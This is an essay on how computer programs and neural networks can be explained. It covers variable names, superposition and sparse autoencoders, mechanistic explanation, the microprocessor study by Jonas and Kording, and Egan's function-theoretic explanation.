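The scores are hard to interpret as measures of meaning. They can understate how much meaning was recovered, because fname would count as wrong if the programmer had written filename. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues asked 334 people to name things in given programming scenarios, and found that two developers were unlikely to choose the same name. The scores can also overstate how much meaning was recovered. DIRE did best on simple names like len, which it got right 60% of the time even in functions that weren't in its training data. A variable called len holds the length of something, but we can't tell from the name whether that is a list of prices or of ages. In Egan's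 terms, a length is closer to mathematical than to cognitive content.

Both models also take one function at a time as input. If the shop's program and the age program each had a function that contained only y = x + 5, these models, and any better model of the same kind, would have to predict the same names for both.

### What names do for programmers

Several experiments have measured how much harder code is to understand without meaningful names. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) explains that experimenters sometimes replace names with meaningless ones to force readers to build their understanding up from the syntax, because a good name lets them start from an idea of the code's purpose.

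In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt tested 72 professional developers online. Each developer looked for one defect in each of six short pieces of code, some with whole words as names, some with abbreviations and some with single letters. Three of the defects were semantic, meaning that the code ran but did the wrong thing. One function, for example, was supposed to join two lists but put the second list's elements in the wrong places. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6, it would return 1, 2, 3, 6, 0, 0. This output is a mistake because the function is meant to join lists, not because of anything in how its variables are wired.

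The developers found 0.78 semantic defects per minute when the names were words, compared with about 0.65 when they were abbreviations or letters, a difference of 19%. Abbreviations were no better than letters. The other three defects were syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, and the style of name made no significant difference to finding them. Schankin, Berger and Holt found a similar pattern with 88 Java developers in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*. More descriptive names helped these developers find a semantic defect about 14% faster but did not help with syntax errors. Only the more experienced developers clearly benefited.

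However, the 19% difference mostly reflects the effect of having to look meanings up, not of lacking them altogether. Every piece of code that Hofmeister and colleagues used began with comments, and in the versions with letters and abbreviations, these explained what each variable originally meant. Developers who forgot what d meant could scroll up and check, and they did spend longer on the comments in those versions.

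Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, removed the meanings of variable names more thoroughly. They took six functions from widely used Java packages, hid the function names and comments, and asked nine professional developers what each function did. For each function, some developers saw the original variable names. The others started with the letters a, b, c and so on, and then saw the real names revealed in two stages. The developers with the original names were significantly faster on three of the functions. On one of these, which finds the first occurrence of any of several strings, they took between 2 and 7 minutes, while the others took between 12.5 and 22.

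One function reverses the part of an array between two positions, leaving out the element at the second position. The developers who started with letters as variable names all missed this exception until they saw the name endIndexExclusive, although the code visibly subtracted 1. One of them said he had seen the −1 from the start but had not treated it correctly. The name drew his attention to that part of the wiring but gave him no causal fact that he couldn't have found in the code.

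In two other functions, the original names hindered some developers. One function replaces individual characters with others. Its inputs are named searchChars and replaceChars, and two of the four developers who saw those names wrongly concluded that it replaces one whole string with another. All the developers who started with letters instead of names got it right. In the other function, an integer is named targetSting (a misspelling of "string"). One developer with the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer, while everyone who started with letters succeeded. These results don't show that letters are better, because the groups were very small and the letter groups eventually saw the names too. They do show that a name is somebody's claim about a variable and can be false, which is also true of the labels that researchers attach to parts of networks.

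### Units, directions and superposition

A neural network has no original list of variables to recover. The obvious candidates are the units. In a layer with two units, the activations are a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point on a plane. Each unit is one axis of that plane and could be a variable, but so could any other direction. If the layer only multiplied and added, no direction would be special, because we could rotate the plane, adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, and get the same outputs. But a threshold acts on each unit separately, so the units' own directions do matter. Olah calls these directions a privileged basis. He compares this to a processor whose instructions act on bytes, which encourages people to store each piece of information in whole bytes rather than scatter its bits around the memory.

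This gives a network some reason to use one unit per meaningful variable, but many units are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same problem with larger components and that some representations may be spread over several layers. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as each feature is rarely present.

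Two units can store three features in this way. Suppose the network represents A by the activations (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87). These are three directions at 120° to one another. When several features are present, their activations add up. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results:

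| Features present | Activations | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, a threshold at zero removes the negative scores and leaves the right answer. When A and B are both present, each appears at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the layer looks the same as when none is present. If each feature independently occurs in one input out of 100, two or more occur together in only about three inputs out of 10,000, so the arrangement works well. If each occurs in half of the inputs, it fails half the time. Someone who examined only the first unit would see it respond to all three features and might wrongly conclude that the network does not distinguish them.

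### Sparse autoencoders

If the superposition hypothesis is right, researchers need a method that can find more directions than there are units. The most popular in recent years has been the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the activations of the one they want to understand. Its first layer turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and its second layer tries to rebuild the activations from them. Each latent has its own direction. A common training procedure makes the following quantity as small as possible:

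$$\left\lVert a - \sum_i z_i d_i \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $d_i$ is the unit-length direction of latent $i$, and $z_i$ is that latent's activity, which is never negative. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises activity, so that only a few latents are active for any input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. With three latents, an autoencoder could learn the directions of A, B and C in the example above.

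With a fourth latent, the autoencoder might learn the wrong features. When A and B occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder can rebuild them by setting the latents for A and B to 1, with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that pointed in the direction (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild them with a penalty of λ. If A and B often occurred together, training would therefore tend to produce a latent for the combination, although the network has no separate feature for it.

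Sharkey and colleagues describe related problems in practice. As autoencoders get larger, a latent for cats may split into latents for Siamese cats, Persian cats and so on. A latent for words that begin with "e" may stop responding to "elephant" because another latent already covers that word. The latents also depend on the training text. Autoencoders trained on general text often lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chatbot conversations have one.

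Autoencoders also rebuild activations imperfectly. When researchers inserted the output of an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The errors are partly systematic, which suggests that autoencoders regularly miss something the network uses. Even a perfect autoencoder would find only the variables, and researchers would still have to work out from the weights how the network computes one from another.

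Sharkey and colleagues concluded in January 2025 that the field needed clearer concepts as well as better tools. They also discussed training networks to be easier to divide, though most direct attempts had worsened performance without fully removing superposition. Later that year, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* described networks trained this way, with most of their weights equal to zero. Williams and colleagues, in a version of their paper that cites work from 2026, still treat how to divide networks into parts as an open problem.

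### What counts as a feature

This is difficult partly because researchers disagree about what an autoencoder is supposed to find. Olah considers several definitions of a feature. Under the simplest, a feature is a meaningful property of the input that people can put into words, such as the presence of a car, and that the network encodes as a direction. He objects that this excludes any feature humans don't understand. The definition also requires both a vehicle (the direction) and a content (the property), so a researcher who has found a direction but can't interpret it hasn't yet found a feature under this definition.

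Some researchers call any function of the input a feature. This definition doesn't depend on human concepts, but it is too broad. A detector for cars and a detector for "cars and cats" would both count as features, though Olah thinks the first corresponds to something important in the world and the second is an arbitrary mixture.

He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be decomposed, although he admits that this is fuzzy. The definition also assumes that there is one such decomposition. He suggests as an alternative that features are whatever would ideally get its own unit if the network had enough units. But this describes a different, larger network, and it is hard to see how to check it by examining the actual network, or how many units would be enough.

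Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. In biology, a researcher may study an organ, a cell or an ion channel, and none of these is the one correct level. They think we should judge a division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding, and that the best one may depend on the researcher's goal. Formal work on causal models also allows the same system's variables to be grouped in more than one way. On this view, it need not be a failure when a cat latent splits, since "cat" and "Siamese cat" are both useful categories at different levels of detail.

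This seems right about cats, but it is a weaker defense of "words that begin with e, except elephant", because that category is not a finer or coarser version of a useful one. Anyone who used it to predict what the network does with words beginning with "e" would be wrong about "elephant", so it does badly by Williams and colleagues' own standard. We can accept that there are several good ways to divide a system's state and still reject many others.

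## Explaining a system by its parts and their causal connections

Once people have divided a system's state into variables, they can try to explain its behaviour by describing how those variables affect one another. Philosophers of science call such explanations mechanistic. They developed a detailed account of them mostly with biology and neuroscience in mind, and now apply it to computers too.

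Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. On their view, according to Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), a mechanism consists of entities and activities. Entities are parts, with properties such as location and structure. Activities are what the parts do to bring about change, and have properties such as rate and duration. Povich's *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* reports a rough consensus that a mechanism is an organised collection of entities and activities that produces, underlies or maintains a phenomenon, and that a mechanistic explanation provides information about that mechanism.

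Povich's example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between two nerve cells, which neuroscientists think is involved in memory. The sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to certain receptors on the receiving cell. These receptors change shape and expose a channel through the cell membrane, but a magnesium ion blocks the channel while the receiving cell is inactive. If the sending cell fires often, a second kind of receptor activates the receiving cell. The magnesium ion then leaves, calcium flows in, and a long chain of reactions produces more receptors of the second kind, so later signals have a stronger effect. This process depends on the order and position of its parts, whereas the concentration of a fluid stays the same however its particles are rearranged, so Povich doesn't count a concentration as the product of a mechanism.

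The parts of a mechanism can themselves be mechanisms, so mechanisms have levels. A component is at a lower level than the mechanism it belongs to. Marr's levels are different because they aren't related as part to whole. A gear is part of a cash register, but the register's algorithm isn't part of the function it computes, since both describe the whole register. According to Craver (2007), a part is a component of a mechanism if changing the part changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes how the part behaves. By this test, the carrying gear is a component of the register, but a sticker on the register's case is a part without being a component.

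Povich also counts "contextual" explanations as mechanistic. These describe the surroundings that a mechanism's behaviour depends on, such as the character of its inputs. So a mechanist could explain the delivery fee in the shop's program partly by describing what the courier charges.

### Interventions

Mechanists need a way to distinguish causes from things that merely help us make predictions. An older theory, set out by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, treated an explanation as an argument that deduces what happened from a law of nature and particular facts. Povich (2017) describes two well-known problems with this theory in *Model and World*. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, but we can deduce the height from the shadow equally well, and the shadow doesn't explain the height. A falling barometer predicts a storm but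 doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

James Woodward's interventionist account (2003) handles both cases. On this account, x causes y if an intervention on x changes the value of y. An intervention changes x without changing anything else that could affect y independently of x. If someone pushes the barometer's needle down by hand, no storm follows. Shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't shorten the pole. The test also gives the right causal direction for the program line y = x + 5, since changing x affects y but changing y doesn't affect x.

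The test gives results without anyone knowing what x and y stand for, but someone must have picked them out as variables. It also fits awkwardly with Craver's test for components, which relies on interventions on parts and wholes. A mechanism consists of its parts, so changing a part changes the mechanism, and it's hard to see how anyone could change one while holding the other fixed. Povich mentions several critics who think the interventions Craver's original account needs are impossible for conceptual reasons.

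### The mapping requirement

David Kaplan and Craver proposed in 2011 that a model explains mechanistically only if its variables map onto components of the mechanism, and the relations between those variables onto causal relations between the components. They used this requirement to criticise a model of finger movement by Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985). In the experiments behind the model, people moved both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. At slow speeds, they could move their fingers either in mirror image or in parallel. Above a certain speed, those who had started in parallel switched involuntarily to mirror image.

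The model describes this with one equation for ϕ, the difference between the fingers' positions in their cycles, which is 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a \sin\phi - 2b \sin 2\phi$$

The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Close to ϕ = π, a small deviation changes at a rate of about (a − 4b) times its size, so it dies away only if b is more than a quarter of a. Below that ratio, the deviation grows until the fingers settle into mirror-image movement, which is always stable. The equation therefore predicts the switch, but a and b don't correspond to any nerve or muscle, so Kaplan and Craver say the equation describes the pattern without explaining it.

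Defenders of the model point out that it makes accurate predictions and also fits two people coordinating their limbs. Povich relays the mechanists' reply that barometers make accurate predictions too. The comparison is a little unfair because the equation includes a genuine cause. Speeding up the metronome makes the fingers switch, whereas moving a barometer's needle doesn't bring on a storm. The equation doesn't describe the mechanism between the metronome and the fingers, which Kelso and colleagues later investigated separately.

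In his dissertation, Povich argues that the mapping requirement is too strong, because we can explain something by saying what its mechanism is *not* like, which gives information about the mechanism without mapping onto any part of it. This seems to make explaining too easy. "The cash register doesn't run on steam" gives some information about its mechanism, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of how the register adds. (Egan also rejects the requirement, for explanations that cite the mathematical function a system computes.)

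### Functional analysis

Psychologists often explain an ability without mentioning any part of the brain. The standard account of how they do this is Robert Cummins's functional analysis. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, describes the version in Cummins's 1983 book as explaining a complex capacity by an organised set of simpler ones, which Cummins calls a program. For example, we can explain a cash register's ability to total a bill by its abilities to store a running total, add a digit, carry, and display the result, without describing its gears or transistors.

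Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are really incomplete mechanistic explanations, or "mechanism sketches". Drawing on Rumana's reconstruction, we can set out their argument like this:

1. A functional analysis explains what a system does by citing an organised set of occurrences inside it, such as adding a digit and carrying.
2. Occurrences and the objects involved in them depend on each other. Nothing carries unless some object does the carrying, and not every object can.
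3. So a description of the occurrences alone is an incomplete description of what the behaviour depends on. A mechanistic explanation describes the same occurrences along with the objects.
4. If two explanations represent the same kind of dependence, they belong to the same kind of explanation.
5. So a functional analysis is a mechanistic explanation with the objects left out.

Critics mostly accept that occurrences and objects depend on each other. Lawrence Shapiro, for instance, agrees but denies that an explanation has to mention both. He cites an experiment by Saul Sternberg (1969), who showed people a short list of numbers and then, after a delay, a single test number. They pulled one lever if the number had been on the list and another if it hadn't, and they took equally long either way. If people had stopped as soon as they found a match, "yes" should have been faster, because with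 a list of six they would have checked 3.5 numbers on average when the test number was there and all six when it wasn't. Sternberg concluded that people always check the whole list. This explains why the times were equal, and it's hard to see what naming the nerve cells involved would add.

Daniel Weiskopf and Alexander Rosenberg object that functional descriptions apply to more systems than descriptions of parts do. Mechanical and electronic cash registers can go through the same steps, so a description of the steps covers both, while a description of gears covers only the mechanical ones. Jaegwon Kim had argued in 1992 that such generalisations aren't reliable. Jadeite and nephrite are both called jade and share several properties, but they are different minerals with different causal powers, so what we learn about one may not hold for the other. The problem is less serious for cash registers,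 because people design them to behave alike whatever they are made of.

Rumana accepts that the argument fails for explanations of general types of behaviour, and for explanations of why one thing happened *rather than* another, like Sternberg's. She defends it only for explanations of a single event that cover everything that made a difference to it. If we want everything that led to one person pulling one lever on one occasion, we have no reason to leave out the objects. This is a large concession, because people who want to understand a program usually want to know how it works in general, or why it did one thing and not another, and the restricted argument has little bearing on most of their questions.

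Weiskopf also objects that if a functional analysis is incomplete until someone explains how each of its elements works, then an explanation of those elements is incomplete in the same way, and so on down. Povich replies that identifying the part that performs a step is different from explaining how that part performs it. We can say which circuit does the carrying and stop there. He also thinks that some functional analyses might already be complete. Mechanists distinguish a sketch, which has gaps where relevant details should be, from a schema, which leaves out only details that don't matter for the type of mechanism in question. If a functional analysis can be a schema, Piccinini and Craver were wrong to call all functional analyses sketches, though they could still be right that all such analyses are mechanistic.

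One could also deny that explanations belong together just because they represent the same kind of dependence. Some philosophers classify explanations by their form, such as whether they use differential equations. Rumana replies that there can be several good ways to classify explanations, and the argument needs only one. Part of this dispute is probably verbal. Povich describes Eric Hochstein's distinction between explanations that are mechanistic in a broad sense, which give information about a mechanism in any terms, and those that are mechanistic in a narrow sense, which depict it as a machine with distinct parts. Functional analyses can be mechanistic in the broad sense but not the narrow one.

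### Rumana's argument about tasks

Rumana herself objects to the claim that a functional analysis cites only what happens inside the system. She argues that the analysis also has to represent the task, and that the task may not be part of any mechanism.

The result to explain in Sternberg's experiment was that people nearly always pulled the correct lever. Ink marks on paper formed digits, which stood for numbers. Which lever was correct depended on Sternberg's instructions and on whether the test number was on the list. All of this is outside the participant, and Rumana thinks the links between ink marks, numbers and correctness aren't causal. A functional analysis explains people's success by matching each element of the task with a stage in the person: reading the digits, representing the numbers, checking whether the test number was on the list, reaching a verdict and pulling a lever.

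She points out that matching the order of the stages isn't enough, since any two chains of five steps match in that respect. Each stage must also "register" the corresponding element of the task. Zednik's condition for the loan assessor is similar, because it compares the program's outputs with the actual risk of lending to the people the inputs describe. But the task doesn't determine everything about the mechanism, such as whether people keep checking after they find a match. Sternberg had to measure reaction times to find that out.

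Rumana argues only that, if tasks are independent of the mechanisms that perform them, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. If a task is just whatever a mechanism does, or has the function of doing, the sketch argument survives in her restricted form. A mechanist might also accept that tasks are independent but deny that behaviour depends on this matching, in which case representing it wouldn't explain anything. Rumana replies that the matching is a condition for getting the answer right, even though it doesn't produce anything.

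Her account of tasks includes abstract objects such as numbers and propositions, which many philosophers of science would rather do without. A weaker point doesn't need them. If a cash register charges too little, the total counts as wrong because of the prices and the shop's purpose in using the register, not because of its gears. A mechanist could reasonably reply that the explanation can include the prices and the purpose as context, but it would then extend well outside the register's wiring.

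### The radio and the microprocessor

Most of these arguments are about the brain, for which nobody has the full wiring diagram or knows the correct explanation. A few scientists have instead asked what biologists' methods would reveal about a machine that engineers already understand.

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist, asked in a 2002 essay whether a biologist could fix a radio. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) recounts his suggestion that biologists would obtain many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles at short range, and try to match the damaged components to the faults. He thought that someone understands a system when they can repair it.

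Jonas and Kording wanted something closer to the brain in complexity, so they chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I and, in almost identical form, in Atari's games console. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). From this, the team built a simulation that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. The simulation can run real games and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data for each second the chip runs.

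Jonas and Kording used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each, producing more than 250 frames per game. Nobody played the games, partly because the simulation is far too slow, so each behaviour was a game starting up.

We know what a good explanation of this chip looks like because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, for example as an order to add the contents of two registers. It then switches on the unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains one-bit adders, which take two binary digits and produce a sum and a carry, so 1 and 1 give 0 with 1 carried. The adders consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip to see whether they would lead to a similar description.

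In one experiment, they disabled transistors one at a time, which is like studying patients with brain damage. They forced each transistor's input high so that it stayed on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 of the transistors, this made no difference to any game, and for 1,560 it stopped all three. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (These numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) A neuroscientist might be tempted to call the ones that only Donkey Kong needed "Donkey Kong transistors".

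Forcing the transistor on does cause *Donkey Kong* to fail to start, while the other two games still start, and the intervention is a very clean one. But as Jonas and Kording point out, it would be badly wrong to conclude that the transistor's job has something to do with *Donkey Kong*, because the transistors carry out simple operations that have nothing to do with any particular game. Perhaps only one of the games used a certain instruction before its first frame. Any transistor essential to that instruction would then look specific to that game.

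They also tried several methods that neuroscientists use on recordings and wiring diagrams:

| Method | Result | What we know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors in one region by their connections | Several apparent types, including some that store state and some that act as inverters | It has only one physical type of transistor, used in different ways |
| Compare each transistor's switching rate with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few of them | The five examples they showed have no direct role in setting that brightness |
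| Look for joint activity among 64 transistors | Pairs were almost unrelated, but the group was far from independent | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Average the activity over each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products that tell us little about how information flows |

Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of a second signal made from the second signal's own past. Because it tests only prediction, the result would be positive for barometer readings and storms, even though barometers don't cause storms. Applied to five regions of the chip, the method correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, a special register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it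 suggested an interaction between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

Finally, they recorded all the transistors at once and used an algorithm to describe the activity as a mixture of six patterns. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. When they compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew, two closely followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal for whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it. So the method found real and important variables, but it didn't show what the chip does with them. Without the list of known signals, the patterns would also have been much harder to identify.

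### Why the methods failed

Jonas and Kording mostly blame the methods. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current methods. They suggest experiments that isolate one computation at a time, for example by making the chip repeat the same sum while disabling its transistors. They also suggest algorithms that look for hierarchical structure. They add that a better theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

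I think this diagnosis is correct but incomplete, and it limits what we can conclude from the study about wiring in general. Most of the study's methods used recordings of activity and ignored the wiring diagram, even though it was available. Estimating statistically whether the accumulator affects the registers makes little sense when one can trace the wires between them. So the study doesn't show that an engineer with only the diagram and plenty of time would fail.

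Others think the researchers looked at the wrong level of organisation. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* emphasises that the answer was available beforehand as an algorithmic flow chart, and that intervening on the processor still didn't explain how it works. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that describing each module's function and then adding the wiring diagram might give a hierarchical description that would satisfy electrical engineers, though it warns that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. The textbook description of the chip, which is mostly about registers and adders and rarely mentions single transistors, supports this view. But larger parts aren't enough. Jonas and Kording note that disabling the whole graphics chip might reveal roughly where some functions are located, but they deny that this would amount to understanding.

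A third possibility is that Jonas and Kording were missing the meanings of the signals. To recognise a circuit as an adder, one has to treat its voltages as binary digits, and they say that searching for an adder would need a good grasp of binary encoding. Egan calls this kind of meaning mathematical content. The chip's bytes can also stand for things in a game, such as the position of a barrel, but that content belongs to the game's program. An engineer can understand the 6502 completely without having heard of *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording were asking how the processor computes, so if they were missing meanings, it was the mathematical ones they needed. Explaining why the barrel fell would also require knowing what the bytes stand for in the game.

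The three diagnoses are compatible, and the study can't show how much each contributed. A useful further experiment would give a better method the same data but no information about binary numbers or adders. If the method found the registers and the arithmetic unit by itself, and people could then see how they worked, that would count against the idea that the main obstacle was not knowing what the variables meant.

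### The mechanists' reply

None of this refutes mechanistic explanation, because mechanists have always said that an explanation must describe how the parts are organised, often at several levels. A list of 186 transistors and the game each one stops doesn't describe this organisation, so it is at best raw material for a mechanistic explanation. The textbook account is a good example of one because it describes transistors inside gates, gates inside adders and adders inside the arithmetic unit.

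This reply seems correct to me, but it makes mechanistic explanation harder to achieve than the definition suggests. Craver's test wouldn't have ruled out Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistors". Forcing such a transistor on changes whether the game starts, and starting the game presumably changes how the transistor switches, so the transistor passes as a component of the mechanism that starts *Donkey Kong*. It is one in a sense, but the test doesn't show what the transistor contributes or that it should be grouped with others into an adder.

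The textbook account also describes more than wiring. The names "adder" and "register" describe what parts do, and "adder" does so in terms of numbers. A mechanist could replace "adder" with a table of which voltages lead to which. Such a table would be easy to follow for a one-bit adder, but a table for the whole processor would make it very hard to see why the circuits are connected the way they are.

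### Neural networks as mechanisms

A trained network resembles the simulated chip in that researchers can record and change everything in it. Rabiza argues that they should study it as mechanists study organisms, by breaking it into functional parts (decomposition), finding what in the network carries out each function (localisation), and putting the parts back together to check the result (recomposition). He illustrates recomposition with work on an image classifier, in which researchers set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy circuits they thought they understood, then compared its behaviour with the original's. This test is close to Lazebnik's idea that understanding a radio means being able to fix it.

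Rabiza considers the objection that a neural network isn't really a mechanism, because it usually exists as a set of matrix calculations and the chip that runs it doesn't have a separate physical part for each unit. He replies that a description of a network is a mechanism sketch in Piccinini and Craver's sense, which deliberately leaves out some physical structure. He also uses Piccinini's account of computing systems as mechanisms whose function is to compute. But if the missing hardware details don't matter, "sketch" seems the wrong word by Povich's definitions, under which a description that omits only irrelevant details is a schema. The more serious gaps are between single units and the behaviour of the whole network, and those would remain even if someone specified every transistor.

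He is also cautious about how far the approach can go. The circuits in the image classifier explained a family of ten units in the fifth layer of a network with 22 layers and more than five million parameters. In many networks, each part's function may depend so heavily on the others that the network can't be usefully divided. He suggests researchers might then have to study the overall pattern of connections. In Creel's terms, he thinks mechanistic work mainly improves structural transparency and may not reveal the algorithm of the whole system.

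In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat neural networks as mathematical objects that people have to study empirically. They think we already know essentially everything about a network's lowest level, but not the variables it computes with. They compare these variables to subatomic particles because researchers have to posit both before they can find them. They believe that a network's internal computations already contain an explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers can extract it.

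This leads them to a stricter standard than predicting the right outputs. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to a network, over some set of data, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's actual activations. Suppose a network computes x + 5 by adding seven in one layer and subtracting two in the next. An explanation on which the network adds two and then three will always predict the right output, but when x is 20, it predicts 22 after the first layer, where the network has 27. The standard resembles Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, and it has the advantage that researchers can measure how well an explanation meets it.

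Faithfulness isn't enough for a good explanation, because the complete list of a network's weights would predict every activation perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that perfect low-level knowledge can leave us without understanding, and they want explanations that also compress what the network does into a form people can grasp. It is an open question whether most networks have such explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the claim that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and they describe it as a conjecture the field has to rely on.

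The two accounts disagree about how many correct explanations a network has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a single ideal explanation for others to match. Rabiza allows descriptions at several levels and says that practical considerations and people's interests determine where to stop. This is closer to the view of Williams and colleagues. Rabiza's view seems more realistic for engineers debugging a network and customers who want to know why it turned them down, although both groups still need their explanations to be true of the same network.

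Ayonrinde and Jaburi also appeal to content, because they describe networks as computing over representations and count a pattern of activations as a representation only if it corresponds in the right way to features of the input, and through them to the outside world. But their measure of faithfulness compares only activations. The loan assessor's internal state, for example, might track either foolhardiness or past poverty. If the two traits always went together in the data, an explanation that called the state "foolhardiness" would predict the same activations as one that called it "past poverty", so the two explanations would be equally faithful.

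## Explaining a system by the function it computes

Mechanists explain what a system does by describing its parts and how they affect one another. Egan thinks we can also explain it by naming the mathematical function the system computes, even when we know little about its parts. She calls this function-theoretic explanation (*Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, 2017). A researcher first claims that the system computes a function mathematicians already understand, such as addition, and then shows how computing it in the system's normal environment amounts to exercising the capacity we wanted to explain.

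One of her examples is reaching for a cup. Shadmehr and Wise proposed in 2005 that the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the cup. If the cup is 40 cm in front of you and 10 cm to the right, and your hand is 25 cm in front and 5 cm to the left, the difference is 15 cm forward and 15 cm to the right, which is how far the hand has to move. Subtraction is not specific to hands, and a ship's computer could use it to plot a course.

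Because the function is so general, the second step needs facts about the environment. Ullman proposed in 1979 that we see the shape of a moving object by computing the one rigid shape that fits three views of four points on it. This works for most objects because they keep their shape as they move, but it wouldn't work for a jellyfish, which changes shape as it swims.

Egan argues that naming the function makes sense of what might otherwise look like a list of unrelated inputs and outputs. Naming the function also lets us predict the outputs for inputs nobody has tried.

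### How the brain holds the eyes still

When you look from one object to another, your eyes jump and then stay where they are. People can hold them at any position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness. The muscles need a steady signal to do this, because the eyes spring back towards the centre when the muscles relax. But the signal that makes the eyes jump is a brief burst, which represents how fast they should turn. Something has to convert the burst into a steady signal that represents where they should stay.

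The conversion requires integration, which adds up velocity over time. If v(t) is the velocity of the eyes at time t, and θ is their position in degrees to the right of centre, then

$$\theta(T) = \theta(0) + \int_0^T v(t)\,dt$$

Suppose the eyes start at 5° and turn right at 300° per second for 0.04 seconds. They move 12° and end at 17°. If they then turn left at 200° per second for 0.05 seconds, they move back 10° and end at 7°. Between movements the velocity is zero, so the integral stays the same, and the signal to the muscles should too.

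A single nerve cell can't integrate properly because its activity leaks away, as Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, explains. Cells that excite one another can make up for the leak. A simplified model treats the position signal as a single number s:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\frac{1-w}{\tau}\,s + g\,e$$

Here e is the burst, g sets how strongly the circuit responds to it, τ sets how slowly a single cell's activity leaks away, and w is the share of the leak that the other cells replace. If τ is 0.1 seconds and w is 0, s loses 99% of its value within half a second. If w is 0.9, that takes ten times as long. If w is exactly 1, the leak disappears from the equation, so s keeps its value except during a burst.

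Seung's 1996 model of the circuit has many cells in place of the single number. The network has a line of stable states, each representing a different eye position. A burst pushes the network off this line, and the network then settles at another point on the line. Every cell connects to every other, and any of them can receive the burst. Only the state of the whole network, and not that of any single cell or smaller group, represents the position of the eyes.

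Integration keeps the eyes still only because of the eye's mechanics. Robinson, who modelled this system, points out that the eye muscles can't contract against each other and that the load they move never varies. One equation can therefore relate the activity of the cells that drive the muscles to the position of the eye. An arm, by contrast, needs a stronger signal to stay at the same angle when it is holding a heavy bag.

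Egan uses this case against Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables map onto components of a mechanism. The output of the integration corresponds to a state of the whole network, and a network isn't one of its own components. By their standard, the model would therefore explain nothing, despite including a detailed account of the network. Mechanists could relax the requirement and let variables correspond to the network's overall organisation, but Egan thinks any model would then meet it as long as some neural hardware realises the function. This is a good objection to the requirement as Kaplan worded it, but a weaker one to mechanistic explanation in general. An account of how cells compensate for one another's leaks describes parts and their effects, and Egan accepts that an account of how the integrator works would be mechanistic in an intuitive sense.

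### Mirroring

Marr wanted to know both which function a system computes and why it computes that one. For the eye-movement system, we might ask why the circuit integrates its input rather than, say, averaging it. Oron Shagrir's *The brain as a model of the world* (2014) uses this system as one of three examples of the brain mirroring mathematical relations in its surroundings. On his reading of Marr, a function is right for a task because the relation between the internal states is the same as the relation between the things they represent.

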